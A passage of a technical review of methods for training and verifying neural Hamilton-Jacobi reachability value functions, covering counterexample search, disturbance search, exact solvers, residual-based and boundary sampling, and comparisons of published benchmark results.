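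These figures measure the whole loop of searching and retraining, so they reflect the quality of the search only indirectly. They also lack error bars, and such loops vary a lot between runs. When *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* repeated the gradient-based procedure on the robot arm from three random initialisations, the mean time was 7,955 seconds and the standard deviation was 10,340 seconds. A 10% difference in the table would therefore mean little, but a factor of ten or more on several tasks is hard to attribute to chance, and the improvement is largest where the stalling argument predicts trouble.

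### Searching for a disturbance

The searches described so far look for a bad state under a fixed policy with no disturbance. If there is a disturbance, a rollout test also needs a value for it at each moment, and choosing those values at random makes for a poor test.

Suppose a gust can change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.2 in either direction. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) treats this kind of case, in which the disturbance adds directly to the control. It replaces the two inputs with a single one that has a smaller bound, since the worst disturbance cancels part of the control. The cart is left with an acceleration of 0.8 and needs v²/1.6 units to stop. At (0.6, −1) that is 0.625 units, so the state is unsafe, although without gusts the cart would have stopped with 0.1 to spare. The cart hits the wall only if the gusts push it that way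 almost constantly and at nearly full strength. If the gusts change at random every tenth of a second, they mostly cancel out, and the chance of a collision is well below one in a million. A search for the worst gusts can find the collision more easily, because it only has to detect that pushing towards the wall makes things worse.

Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025), in *MADR*, describe a search of this kind for DeepReach networks. From a given state, it proceeds as follows.

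1. Draw many random disturbance sequences around a mean sequence, which is zero at first.
2. Simulate each sequence against the learned controller, which at every step picks the control that raises V̂ fastest.
3. Record the smallest margin on each trajectory, and make the sequence with the lowest one the new mean.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds.

The lowest margin found becomes a training label for the state. If V̂ is positive and the simulated margin is zero or less, the search has found a disturbance that defeats the learned controller, though, as with any failed rollout, another controller might have survived. When the simulation stops before the end of the horizon, Teoh and colleagues take the minimum of the simulated margin and V̂ at the last state. A label below zero may then come from an error in V̂ at that last state, even if the trajectory never fails. The trajectory counts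 as a counterexample only if it enters the failure set.

A second search reverses the roles, optimising the control against the disturbance that lowers V̂ fastest. It can reveal states where the network is too pessimistic, but it doesn't prove that those states are safe.

Against one deterministic controller from one known state, a disturbance sequence fixed in advance can be as strong as an opponent who reacts. The reacting opponent produces a single trajectory, and replaying the same disturbances produces it again. This holds even in the discrete-time game that *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses, where the disturbance sees each control before responding. The difference between a fixed sequence and a reacting opponent does matter for the claim that a state is unsafe under every controller. For example, a pursuer who has committed to turning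 left can lose to an evader who turns right, even if a pursuer who watches and reacts would always win.

If the simulator is differentiable, gradients can guide the search. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, apply gradient ascent jointly to the starting state, the disturbance sequence and unknown parameters such as mass. To map the states the system can reach, they push each trajectory away from the centre of those already simulated. On a linear test system, one gradient step covered clearly more of the reachable set than random sampling did. To look for failures, one could instead push trajectories towards the failure set. Their method returns the convex hull of the simulated states, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Any simulated state inside the failure set proves a failure, but an overlap between the hull and the failure set proves one only when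 the true reachable set is convex, because otherwise the hull can contain states that the system never reaches.

*LEAP-CBF* (2026) measures how large a disturbance must be to cause a failure, instead of only checking whether one can. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning is penalized for every nonzero disturbance and searches for the sequence that makes a fixed fallback controller fail with the smallest total penalty. A state's value is zero if the fallback fails with no disturbance and infinite if no allowed disturbance can make it fail. The values in between rank states by how close they are to failing, which a pass/fail test does not. However, a trained adversary can be poor in some regions, where its failure to find an attack is weak evidence that none exists.

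### What an exhaustive solver adds

All of these searches are forms of falsification. They can prove that a condition fails, but if they find no counterexample, the condition may still fail somewhere. An exhaustive solver determines whether the condition holds over the whole domain.

Yang and colleagues do this by mixed-integer linear programming, a standard form of optimisation in which some variables can only be whole numbers. It requires a network that is piecewise linear, such as one made of ReLU units, which output z = max{0, y} for an input y. Suppose y is known to lie between −1 and 2. The solver replaces the unit by a variable δ, which is 0 or 1, and four linear inequalities:

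z ≥ y, z ≥ 0, z ≤ y + (1 − δ), z ≤ 2δ.

With δ = 1 these force z = y, and with δ = 0 they force z = 0. With one δ for each unit whose input can have either sign, the whole network becomes a list of linear inequalities. The solver then looks for a state in the box with V̂(x) ≥ 0 and V̂(f(x)) ≤ 0. Either it returns such a state, or it proves that the inequalities have no solution. (A returned state at which both values are exactly zero is a borderline case and not a true counterexample.)

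The value networks in the nine tasks have 64 ReLU units, which allow up to 2⁶⁴ combinations of zeros and ones. Some solvers avoid trying them all by using branch and bound. They fix a few of the zeros and ones at a time, bound what the remaining network can output, and discard the entire branch if the bounds rule out a violation. Other solvers split the state space instead. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes one that takes a cell of starting states, bounds where the control loop can lead from it, and splits the cell if the bounds are inconclusive. It returns either "verified" or a concrete counterexample.

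In the cart example, the cell with p between 1 and 1.2 and v between −1 and −0.8 has a lowest possible value of 1 − 1²/2 = 0.5, so one calculation clears every state in it. In the cell with p between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between −1.1 and −0.9, the value can be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2, so the solver has to split the cell. The work is concentrated in cells that the boundary crosses, because the solver has to split them repeatedly. If each cell spans one twentieth of each axis, a flat boundary crosses about 20 cells in two dimensions and about 3 million in six. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that the number of checks grows exponentially in the worst case, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

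Finding a counterexample is usually faster than proving that there is none, because a search can stop at the first bad state, while a proof has to cover every branch. Confirming a counterexample takes one evaluation of the network at x and one at f(x). On the cart with a pole, searching and retraining took 83 seconds to remove the counterexamples, and proving that none remained took another 172 seconds. Yang and colleagues had already trained that network to have fewer linear pieces. Without any measure to reduce the number of pieces, the run exceeded its two-hour limit.

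But the solver can also find counterexamples that the search misses. On the robot arm, Yang and colleagues called it 15 times, each time after boundary-guided backtracking had stopped finding any, and 14 of those calls returned a counterexample. The final proof took only 5.5 seconds. Starting with the gradient search still makes sense, because a newly trained network has many counterexamples and each solver call returns only one.

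*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* tries to narrow this gap with a search that covers the whole state space. It labels random states as violating or not, trains decision trees on the labels, and keeps the boxes where the trees predict violations. It then draws new states from those boxes and tests each one exactly. On the cart with a pole, this reduced the average number of solver calls from 4.7 to 2, but on the robot arm it still took 7 calls on average, compared with 9 for the gradient search. Because the trees learn from random samples, they get no information about a violating region too small for any sample to hit.

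Six of the nine tasks have nonlinear dynamics, which Yang and colleagues replaced with a second neural network to make the whole problem piecewise linear. For these tasks, the solver's counterexamples and proofs apply to the replacement dynamics, so a returned state has to be simulated in the original system to check whether it is a real failure. The encoding also excludes DeepReach's own networks because their sine units are not piecewise linear. Those networks are also larger, with 1,536 units, 24 times as many as the value networks in these tests.

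## Sampling more where the equation error is large

Gradient searches, simulated trajectories and solver calls all add work to training. Using the residual adds less, because training already computes it. Several methods use it to choose the next collocation points, which may remove large errors without first finding a counterexample. Most of these methods come from research on physics-informed neural networks, which learn by reducing the residual of a differential equation. DeepReach is one of these networks. The standard method is residual-based adaptive distribution (RAD), introduced in 2023.

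### How RAD chooses its points

RAD draws collocation points with a density proportional to

|r|ᵏ / mean(|r|ᵏ) + c,

where the mean is taken over the whole domain. A larger k concentrates the points where the residual is large, and a larger c spreads them out. *Adaptive Domain Decomposition for Finite Basis Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses k = c = 1, which is the suggested default.

Suppose |r| is 0.1 on 1% of the domain and 0.001 on the rest. The mean is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00199. With k = c = 1, the weight is 0.1/0.00199 + 1 = 51.25 in the small region and 0.001/0.00199 + 1 = 1.50 elsewhere. The small region's share of the samples is therefore

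0.01 × 51.25 / (0.01 × 51.25 + 0.99 × 1.50) ≈ 26%,

instead of the 1% that uniform sampling would give it.

With c = 1, RAD amounts to drawing half of the points uniformly and the other half in proportion to |r|ᵏ, so every part of the domain gets at least half as many points as it would under uniform sampling. Setting c = 0 would raise the small region's share of the points to 50%, and also setting k = 2 would raise it to 99%.

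Nobody knows the residual everywhere, so in practice RAD works from a pool of candidates. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give the steps:

1. Draw a large pool of states and times uniformly.
2. Compute |r| at each of them.
3. Turn the residuals into weights with the formula above.
4. Draw the training batch from the pool according to the weights, using each candidate at most once.

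RAD can therefore choose only from points already drawn by uniform sampling. If 26% of a batch of 4,096 points is to come from the small region, the pool must contain about 1,050 candidates there, which takes at least 105,000 candidates in all. If an even smaller region fills one millionth of the domain and has a residual of 1, with 0.001 everywhere else, the formula gives it 500 times its uniform share, but a pool of 100,000 candidates misses it about 90% of the time.

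Retain-resample-release (R3) sampling partly avoids this problem. In each round, it keeps every point whose residual is above the current average and replaces the others with new uniform points (von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer, 2026, *PINNeval*). In the first example, half of all points would be in the small region after about 70 rounds if the network did not change.

### How RAD changes the loss

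Importance sampling also draws extra points from some regions, but it multiplies each point's loss by a weight, the uniform density divided by the sampling density. In the example, a point in the small region would have a weight of 0.04 and a point elsewhere a weight of 1.33. The expected average of r² stays at 0.0001, as with uniform sampling, and a good choice of density makes the estimate less noisy. RAD leaves out these weights, so its average is 0.0026, about 25 times as large. In *A Variational Framework for Residual-Based Adaptivity in Neural PDE Solvers*, Toscano, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify this omission as the critical difference between RAD and importance sampling.

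A short calculation shows which loss RAD reduces instead. RAD holds the sampling density fixed while the network takes a training step. If the loss at each point is r², a density proportional to |r|ᵏ multiplies that point's gradient by |r|ᵏ, and

|r|ᵏ · ∇(r²) = 2|r|ᵏ⁺¹ · ∇|r| = (2/(k + 2)) · ∇(|r|ᵏ⁺²).

With k = 1, the residual-driven half of the points therefore trains the network to reduce the mean of |r|³, while the uniform half still trains it to reduce the mean of r². The original DeepReach loss is the mean of |r|, and with that loss the same calculation shows that the residual-driven half trains the network to reduce the mean of r².

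If the network could bring the residual to zero everywhere, all of these losses would have the same minimum. In practice a network has to trade some errors against others. Suppose it can lower the residual in the small region only by raising it by the same amount elsewhere, so that the two always add up to 0.1. With a squared loss, training would settle at these values:

| Sampling | Residual on 1% of the domain | Residual elsewhere |
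|---|---|---|
| Uniform, or importance sampling | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| RAD, k = 1, c = 1 | 0.093 | 0.007 |
| RAD, k = 1, c = 0 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| RAD, k = 10, c = 0 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Largest residual only | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The default version of RAD lowers the worst residual by 6% and raises the residual everywhere else almost sevenfold.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how long trajectories stay in the small region. For systems without a disturbance, Jang and Xiao's bound limits an overestimate to the violation summed along the trajectory. For a one-second trajectory that spends a tenth of a second in the small region, that limit is 0.011 with uniform sampling, 0.015 with default RAD and 0.05 with the largest residual as the loss. The order reverses if the trajectory stays in the region for the whole second, as the boat on the centreline does, and the limits are then 0.099, 0.093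 and 0.05.

### Training on the largest residual

The last row of the table is the limit of RAD as k grows, with c = 0. One can also train on the largest residual directly. Toscano and colleagues write this as a game in which an adversary chooses the sampling distribution to maximize the average residual. The adversary's best choice is to put every sample on the point with the largest residual. They add that this loss is rarely used because it is unstable and not differentiable.

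Toscano and colleagues penalise the adversary for moving away from the uniform distribution. The adversary's best choice is then a density proportional to exp(|r|/ε), which concentrates on the single worst point as ε goes to zero. They lower ε slowly, to max|r| / log(2 + n) at iteration n, so a point's weight is proportional to (2 + n)^(|r|/max|r|). If the residuals in the example stayed the same, the small region would get about 50% of the weight after 100 iterations and 99% after 10,000.

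Other methods move the existing points towards larger residuals. *BTD-PINN* (Polimac, 2025) builds on PACMANN, which shifts each point a few steps in the direction in which r² grows fastest. Langevin sampling does the same but adds random noise. Neither method needs a point to start inside a bad region, as long as the residual slopes up towards it. In the boat example, the residual is zero right up to the edge of the bad strip, so these methods would have no slope to follow.

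Langevin sampling also differs from RAD in that it approaches uniform sampling as residuals shrink during training. If the points move for long enough, their density is proportional to exp(r²/β²). With von Bargen and colleagues' β = 0.2, a residual of 0.1 raises the density by only 28%, so the small region gets 1.3% of the points. RAD divides by the mean residual, so it stays just as concentrated when all residuals are tiny.

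These losses support different convergence results.

- Importance sampling gives an estimate that converges to the average loss as the number of points grows. *Provably Accurate Adaptive Sampling for Collocation Points in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) proves something similar for points placed according to the residual's second derivatives, with a tighter error bound than an equally spaced grid gives. Neither result limits local errors.
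- RAD's loss is also an average, so it has the same weakness. It can go to zero while the residual in a thin strip stays at −1, provided that the strip shrinks faster than the residual elsewhere. V̂ on the boat's centreline then stays just as wrong.
- Only a loss based on the largest residual matches the condition in Hofgard's theorem, which covers the error at every state.

No training run computes the true largest residual. In the 2024 fine-tuning test on DeepReach, Hofgard used the maximum over 65,000 uniform samples. A batch of that size has only about a 6% chance of including a point from a region that fills one millionth of the domain. If that point has the largest residual in the batch, it alone determines the training step, whereas an average loss would give it a weight of 1/65,000. This may be why such a short run helped, but the theorem does not cover a maximum over samples.

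### RAD against uniform sampling on five reachability problems

Park and Tu compared RAD with uniform sampling on five reachability problems, using both as baselines for their own sampling method. Both baselines used the same network, optimiser and number of collocation points, and both had the terminal condition and V̂ ≤ l built in. For RAD, they set k = c = 1. They trained each network from three random initialisations. For each trained network, they simulated the system from a million starting states, taking the control and any disturbance from the learned function.

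Their main measure of accuracy is intersection over union. It divides the number of states that are labelled safe and also survive the simulation by the number that are labelled safe, survive, or both. A perfect match gives 1. The table shows means and standard deviations over the three runs, and the share of all starting states that survived.

| Problem | State variables | Intersection over union, uniform | Intersection over union, RAD | Survived, uniform | Survived, RAD |
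|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 | 0.83 ± 0.28 | 0.85 ± 0.22 | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| Two-vehicle pursuit | 3 | 0.970 ± 0.005 | 0.959 ± 0.010 | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| Race car | 7 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 66.8% | 40.2% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.910 ± 0.007 | 0.896 ± 0.002 | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Publisher-subscriber | 40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.8% | 23.2% |

RAD scores higher only on the drone, where the gain is about a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. Two runs at 0.99 and a third at 0.5 would give that standard deviation of 0.28, so the average probably depends mostly on whether one run went wrong. RAD scores slightly lower on the pursuit game and the quadrotor, but three runs are too few to conclude much from such small differences. On the race car, RAD scores 0.28 lower, which is about four times the larger of the two standard deviations.

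On the 40-dimensional problem, almost no state was both labelled safe and safe in simulation, although the learned controllers kept 39% and 23% of the states safe. Both value functions were less accurate than a function that is zero everywhere, which would have a relative error of 1. Their relative errors were 1.77 with uniform sampling and 2.25 with RAD. RAD also had the larger relative error on the other two problems with a known solution (0.43 against 0.35 on the drone and 0.070 against 0.062 on the pursuit game). Training with RAD took 11% to 71% longer.

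Park and Tu write that RAD "offers some improvement" over uniform sampling, but this overstates the results in their table. The best support for the claim is the survival rate, which rose slightly on the drone and the pursuit game. In the pursuit game, however, the pursuer and the evader both steer using the same learned function, so a higher survival rate may only mean that the pursuer got worse.

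Park and Tu also report a measure they call precision, but their printed formula, true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives, normally defines recall. Precision is the share of predicted-safe states that survive, and recall is the share of surviving states that the network labels safe. Their results for the pursuit game, where RAD scored 1.0000, fit only the usual meaning of precision. If that score were recall, the network would have labelled 96.3% of all states safe. That is impossible, because V̂ ≤ l prevents it from labelling states inside the collision disc safe, and only 95.1% of states lie outside the disc. If the score is precision in the usual sense, the network labelled 88.5% of states safe, which is within that limit.

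If the column has the same meaning throughout, RAD's score of 0.42 on the race car would mean that 58% of the states the network labelled safe ended in failure, compared with 29% under uniform sampling. Some of these failures may be due to the learned controller rather than a wrong label. Intersection over union counts both kinds of mismatch equally, so the table's comparison holds under either reading of the column.

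This comparison is only limited evidence against RAD. The researchers who ran RAD had developed a rival method and had little incentive to tune RAD. Neither baseline used DeepReach's time curriculum, in which the training interval grows backward in time, so the results do not show how RAD would affect a full DeepReach solver. But uniform sampling also lacked the curriculum, and RAD did not clearly beat it on any problem.

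Results on other equations are similar. Von Bargen and colleagues compared four adaptive methods with uniform sampling that was redrawn at every iteration. They used nine equations, none of them a reachability problem, with ten runs each. RAD, R3 and the method of Toscano and colleagues had higher median errors than uniform sampling on all nine. RAD's error was between 2.5 and 13 times as large on eight equations and only negligibly larger on the ninth. Langevin sampling did better than uniform sampling on two equations, perhaps because it stays so close to uniform.

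Earlier studies had found RAD better than uniform sampling. Von Bargen and colleagues point out that they may have put the adaptive methods at a disadvantage by keeping each method's original settings but changing the optimiser, from mostly Adam to the newer SOAP. The change of optimiser can't explain Park and Tu's results on the reachability problems, because they used Adam.

### Why larger residuals may be the wrong guide

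Neither comparison tested why RAD did badly, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

Residuals do not locate label errors. In the cart example with V̂ = V + 0.02, the falsely safe states with v below −0.2 have zero residual, so RAD halves the density of samples there. The extra points go mostly to states whose labels are right. Correcting V̂ at these states might eventually correct the labels upstream, but only if training propagates the correction that far.

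The residual also depends on how fast the state changes, because the Hamiltonian multiplies the gradient of V̂ by that rate. The same gradient error therefore produces a larger residual where the state changes faster. This could explain why the results for the race car were so much worse than for the other problems. When its speed v is above 0.5, the car's equations contain terms that grow as 1/v and 1/v², and a 1/v² term is 256 times as large at a speed of 0.5 as at the top speed of 8. RAD may therefore have placed a large share of its samples at low speeds, whether or not the labels there were wrong. Plotting the sampled points against speed would show whether it did.

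The order in which training corrects different times may also matter, because correct values spread backward from the end of the horizon. Suppose that along some trajectory the residual is −0.2 between times 0.5 and 0.6 and zero before that. The learned value at every time before 0.5 is then 0.02 too high, although the residual there is zero. Once training corrects the values between 0.5 and 0.6, a new residual appears just before 0.5, and the correction has to continue back to time zero. RAD ignores this order. If residuals are large at several times at once, it samples many points at early times, where the network learns to match later values that are still wrong.

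*Causality-guided adaptive sampling method for physics-informed neural networks* (2024) argues that the usual residual-based methods no longer suit training that follows the order of time. This makes sense because residuals are often largest at times that training has not yet reached. For DeepReach, one could apply RAD only within the part of the horizon that the curriculum has reached so far. Repeating Park and Tu's comparison with this restriction would test the explanation.

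*RL-PINNs* (2025) argues more generally that choosing points by their current residual oversamples local features and makes the overall solution less stable. This fits the earlier example, in which RAD slightly lowered the worst residual but raised residuals everywhere else.

Finally, the residual may be a weak training signal wherever it is sampled. Feng, Qiu and Bansal blame it for unstable training and poor solutions in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*. Their solver adds approximate values from simulated trajectories as training labels. In Park and Tu's runs, it reached an intersection over union of 0.96 on the race car, compared with 0.70 for uniform sampling and 0.42 for RAD, but it took 306 minutes to train, while RAD took 53. The solver also used a curriculum and a final stage of fine-tuning to correct states falsely classified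 as safe, so the added labels may not account for all of the improvement.

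## Sampling near the safe-set boundary and along predicted trajectories

Several solvers also draw extra training points from a band around the boundary of the predicted safe set, where |V̂| is below some half-width w. Small errors in V̂ change a state's safe or unsafe label only where V̂ is near zero.

If V̂ is wrong by less than w everywhere, this band contains every mislabelled state. V and V̂ lie on opposite sides of zero at such a state, so |V̂| is at most the error |V − V̂|. Invariance counterexamples tend to be in the band too because, as Yang and colleagues note, a state can leave the predicted safe set in one step only if it is already close to the boundary.

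*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds boundary points by bisection. It pairs a state where V̂ is positive with one where it is negative, both from recent simulations, and repeatedly halves the line between them, keeping the half on which the sign changes. On the cart with V̂ = V + 0.02 and velocity −1, a search between positions 0.4 and 0.8 tests 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.475 and converges to 0.48. The true boundary is at 0.5, but a band with w = 0.05 still covers all the falsely safe positions between 0.48 and 0.5.

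### How many points a band adds

The benefit of sampling in a band around the boundary depends on how many points uniform sampling already puts there. In an n-dimensional ball, the outermost 1% of the radius holds 1 − 0.99ⁿ of the volume, which is 2% in two dimensions, 12% in 13 and 33% in 40. If the label depends on only one coordinate, as with a flat wall, a band covering 1% of that coordinate's range holds 1% of the volume in any number of dimensions.

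Suppose a sampler draws 60% of its points from the band and the rest uniformly from the whole domain. If the band holds a share s of the volume, the density of points is 0.4 + 0.6/s times that of fully uniform sampling inside the band, and 0.4 times outside it.

| Boundary | Band's share of the volume | Density in the band, compared with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Flat wall, any dimension | 1% | 60 times |
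| Ball, 2 dimensions | 2% | 31 times |
| Ball, 13 dimensions | 12% | 5.3 times |
| Ball, 40 dimensions | 33% | 2.2 times |

For the 40-dimensional ball, drawing 2.2 times as many uniform points would give the same density in the band and cover the rest of the space better. Lee and colleagues argue that uniform sampling in high dimensions leaves too few points near the boundary. Points there are far apart because the boundary is so large, but a band sampler can raise their density by at most 1/s, a factor of three for this ball. Band sampling therefore helps most when the boundary depends on few of the coordinates.

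Buck and Kim (2026), in *Auto-Adaptive PINNs with Applications to Phase Transitions*, compared sampling where the solution is near zero with residual-based sampling on a different equation, the Allen-Cahn equation, which describes how two mixed fluids separate. Its solution is close to 1 in one fluid and −1 in the other, and passes through zero at the interface. Sampling mostly at the interfaces gave a relative error of 1.5% and a largest error of 0.08, compared with 4.1% and 0.23 for residual-based sampling. Interface sampling worked best when about 60% of the points were adaptive and the rest uniform.

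This result may not carry over to reachability. Buck and Kim chose the interfaces because small errors grow there. In their first example, an error at a point where the solution stays at zero would grow about 150-fold over the run if diffusion did not spread it, whereas errors shrink where the solution is near 1 or −1. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation does not amplify errors near zero in this way. A residual of at most e2 adds at most e2 per unit of time to the error, regardless of the value function's value.

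### When the predicted boundary is in the wrong place

A band follows the network's predicted boundary, so it can miss states where V̂ is wrong by more than w. In the cart example, V̂ is 0.5 too high in the faulty patch near v = −1.5. The cart needs 1.125 units to stop at that velocity, so the patch makes every position from 0.625 to 1.125 falsely safe. A band with w = 0.1 reaches only up to 0.725 and leaves out four fifths of these positions. Training might still remove the patch from its edge inwards, since the band moves as V̂ is corrected. But if a network labels an entire unsafe region as clearly safe, the band has no predicted boundary nearby to follow.

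Networks that score well still make errors of this kind. Lee and colleagues tested MPC-guided DeepReach (MPC stands for model predictive control), the solver by Feng, Qiu and Bansal with the added training labels. On the 40-dimensional publisher-subscriber problem, its intersection over union was 0.983, the highest of the four methods they compared. They also examined 100 two-dimensional slices of the state space, for which a semi-analytic solution gives the true boundary. The network predicted no boundary on nine slices and the wrong number of boundary curves on 72. These slices fill a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space, so the errors barely affect a score based on volume.

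One safeguard is to keep drawing some points uniformly. Another is to construct the boundary without using the network, as *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* does. A trajectory that barely avoids failure touches the edge of the failure set while moving parallel to it. The method searches for these points and integrates the motion backward in time from each, using the control given by Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that optimal trajectories satisfy.

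For the cart, the only such point of contact is p = 0 with v = 0. Going back s seconds from there under full acceleration away from the wall gives v = −s and p = s²/2, which is the parabola p = v²/2. This calculation does not use the network, so the network's errors cannot misplace the samples. However, the maximum principle gives only necessary conditions. With several obstacles, for example, a backward trajectory that grazes one obstacle may pass through another, and that part of it is not on the boundary of the safe set.

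The researchers tested the method on a model of a racing car with eight state variables. They took 40% of the samples from the interior and 60% from the boundary, and trained four networks for each setting. They chose the boundary samples either with the maximum principle or uniformly. After 30,000 epochs, networks with two hidden layers had a failure rate of 0.30 with the maximum principle and 0.66 with uniform sampling. For networks with three hidden layers, the rates were 0.45 and 0.50. With longer training the gap narrowed, and the failure rate fell to 0.08.

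The predicted sets also improved. For two-layer networks after 50,000 epochs, intersection over union rose from 0.46 to 0.73. For three-layer networks after 70,000 epochs, it rose only from 0.72 to 0.75. These scores were computed against a larger DeepReach network trained for 300,000 epochs, so they measure agreement with another learned function with its own errors. The results also compare two ways of choosing boundary points, so they do not measure how much the 60% share itself contributed.

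### Whether boundary points can supply the correction

The value at a boundary state depends on states further along its optimal trajectory. For the exact value function, those later states are also on the boundary, because V stays constant until the smallest margin occurs, so boundary samples can cover them. On the cart, full acceleration away from the wall leads from (0.5, −1) to (0.125, −0.5) and then to (0, 0), and the value is zero at all three states.

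Small errors behave similarly. With the capped function V̂ = min{V + 0.02, p}, the cart starting from (0.49, −1) has a learned value of 0.01 until its velocity reaches −0.2. V̂ then falls to −0.01, which is where the residual is nonzero. A band with w = 0.02 contains the entire trajectory, including the violation that training has to correct. Training on boundary points can therefore correct errors if they are smaller than the band and the solver samples the band at all times.

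But the objection does apply if a solver trains one part of the horizon at a time. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) divide the horizon into windows, train the last window first, freeze it, and use it as the terminal condition for the one before. They warn that an error frozen in one window can spread to all earlier ones, so they correct each window with simulated trajectories before freezing it. Extra boundary points in an earlier window would only train the network to reproduce the frozen error more accurately.

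Trajectories may also pass through only a small part of the band. In the boat example, most points sampled from the band miss the thin strip along the centreline, but the learned control steers the boat straight into it.

### Sampling along trajectories with STEER2REACH

Park and Tu use this idea in STEER2REACH, the sampling method they compared with uniform sampling and RAD. Each training iteration proceeds as follows.

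1. It draws 512 starting states uniformly from the state space.
2. It simulates each of them from time 0 to the end of the horizon in 50 steps. The control raises V̂ as fast as possible and the disturbance lowers it as fast as possible.
3. At every step it adds a small random displacement, √Δt · σ · ξ, where ξ is a standard normal vector and σ = 0.01.
4. From the roughly 26,000 visited states and their times, it draws a random batch of 4,096.
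5. It computes the squared residual at these points and updates the network. The update treats the points as fixed and ignores the fact that a different network would have visited different states.

The next iteration repeats the simulation with the updated network. Unless the dynamics amplify it, the noise displaces the state by only about 0.01 over a one-second run, so most exploration comes from the random starting states. The method uses no time curriculum or training labels. Like the two baselines, it has the terminal condition and V̂ ≤ l built in.

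Jang and Xiao's bound on overestimates, which holds without a disturbance, helps explain why these points are useful. Taking its average over all starting states gives

mean overestimate at time 0 ≤ T × mean |r| over the visited points,

if one ignores the noise and the finite time steps. With a mean residual of 0.01 and a one-second horizon, the learned value is on average at most 0.01 too high. Uniform sampling gives no such bound, because trajectories can spend most of their time in a region that uniform points rarely hit. The bound is still an average, so a few starting states can have much larger errors, and it does not limit how far V̂ can be too low.

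### STEER2REACH against MPC-guided DeepReach

Park and Tu compared STEER2REACH with MPC-guided DeepReach on the five problems they had used for RAD. The table shows means over three runs. Value error is the relative error of V̂ at time 0, which they could compute only for the three problems with known solutions.

| Problem | State variables | Intersection over union, MPC-guided DeepReach | Intersection over union, STEER2REACH | Value error, MPC-guided DeepReach | Value error, STEER2REACH |
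|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.102 | 0.050 |
| Two-vehicle pursuit | 3 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| Race car | 7 | 0.960 | 0.736 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.988 | 0.954 | – | – |
| Publisher-subscriber | 40 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.568 | 0.098 |

STEER2REACH had a lower value error than MPC-guided DeepReach on all three problems where this error could be measured, by factors of 1.3 to 5.8. It also trained faster on every problem, taking 51 minutes instead of 83 on the largest one. It labelled states slightly more accurately on two problems, slightly less accurately on two and much less accurately on the race car. A lower value error does not necessarily mean a more accurate safe set. On the publisher-subscriber problem, for example, MPC-guided DeepReach had a value error of 57% but labelled states almost as accurately as STEER2REACH.

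On the race car, STEER2REACH scored only 0.04 higher than uniform sampling, which is within the spread between runs. Park and Tu attribute the small difference to inaccurate simulated trajectories, which determine where STEER2REACH computes the residual. Small integration errors can cause large errors in a trajectory because of the car's 1/v and 1/v² terms. MPC-guided DeepReach uses its trajectories mainly for training labels, and Park and Tu argue that inaccurate trajectories do less harm to labels.

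None of the three methods tried for keeping the points within the state limits restored performance. Moving stray points back to the limits, either during the simulation or after it, crowded the samples there. Discarding stray points removed mostly later states, so the samples crowded around the start of each trajectory.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. One can still check the equation at a point on an inaccurate trajectory, but a label computed from that trajectory can be wrong. Uniform sampling and RAD, which don't use trajectories, also did badly on the car, with scores of 0.70 and 0.42. The residual may therefore be a poor training signal for this car wherever one samples it, and MPC-guided DeepReach may have done better because of its labels. Simulating the car with much smaller time steps would help distinguish the two explanations. Park and Tu varied the time step only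 on the problems with a known solution, where smaller steps did not always reduce the error.

As the number of state variables in the publisher-subscriber problem increased from 2 to 500, the value error grew much more slowly with STEER2REACH than with uniform sampling. However, each subscriber interacts only with the publisher, so the problem is much simpler than its 500 variables suggest.

Lee and colleagues repeated part of the comparison while testing their own solver. They trained each method at several learning rates and reported the results at the rate with the highest intersection over union.

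| Method | Drone | Quadrotor | Publisher-subscriber | Publisher-subscriber slices with the wrong number of boundary curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.186 | 0.929 | 0.927 | 58% |
| MPC-guided DeepReach | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.983 | 72% |
| STEER2REACH | 0.953 | 0.950 | 0.968 | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.963 | 27% |

In these runs MPC-guided DeepReach scored higher than STEER2REACH on all three problems, including the 40-dimensional one, where Park and Tu had found the opposite. DeepReach, which samples uniformly, reached 0.927 on that problem, although uniform sampling had scored zero in Park and Tu's experiments. DeepReach's average over all the learning rates was only 0.523, with a standard deviation of 0.479, so Park and Tu's zero may be due as much to the training settings as to the sampling.

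Contract2Reach matches the true boundary curves most often in 40 dimensions, but its boundary sampling may not be the reason. It also replaces the residual with a different training target, and the comparison does not test the two changes separately. Lee and colleagues used no boundary sampling on the drone, where Contract2Reach has the highest score of all. For the larger problems, they set the share of near-boundary points to 60%, or 75% at the end of the horizon.

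### Keeping a statistical guarantee when samples are chosen adaptively

Choosing states near the boundary can also reduce the number of simulations needed to check a finished value function. But Lin and Bansal's guarantees assume independent random samples. If each new state depends on the results so far, the share of failures among the chosen states no longer estimates the failure rate in the whole set.

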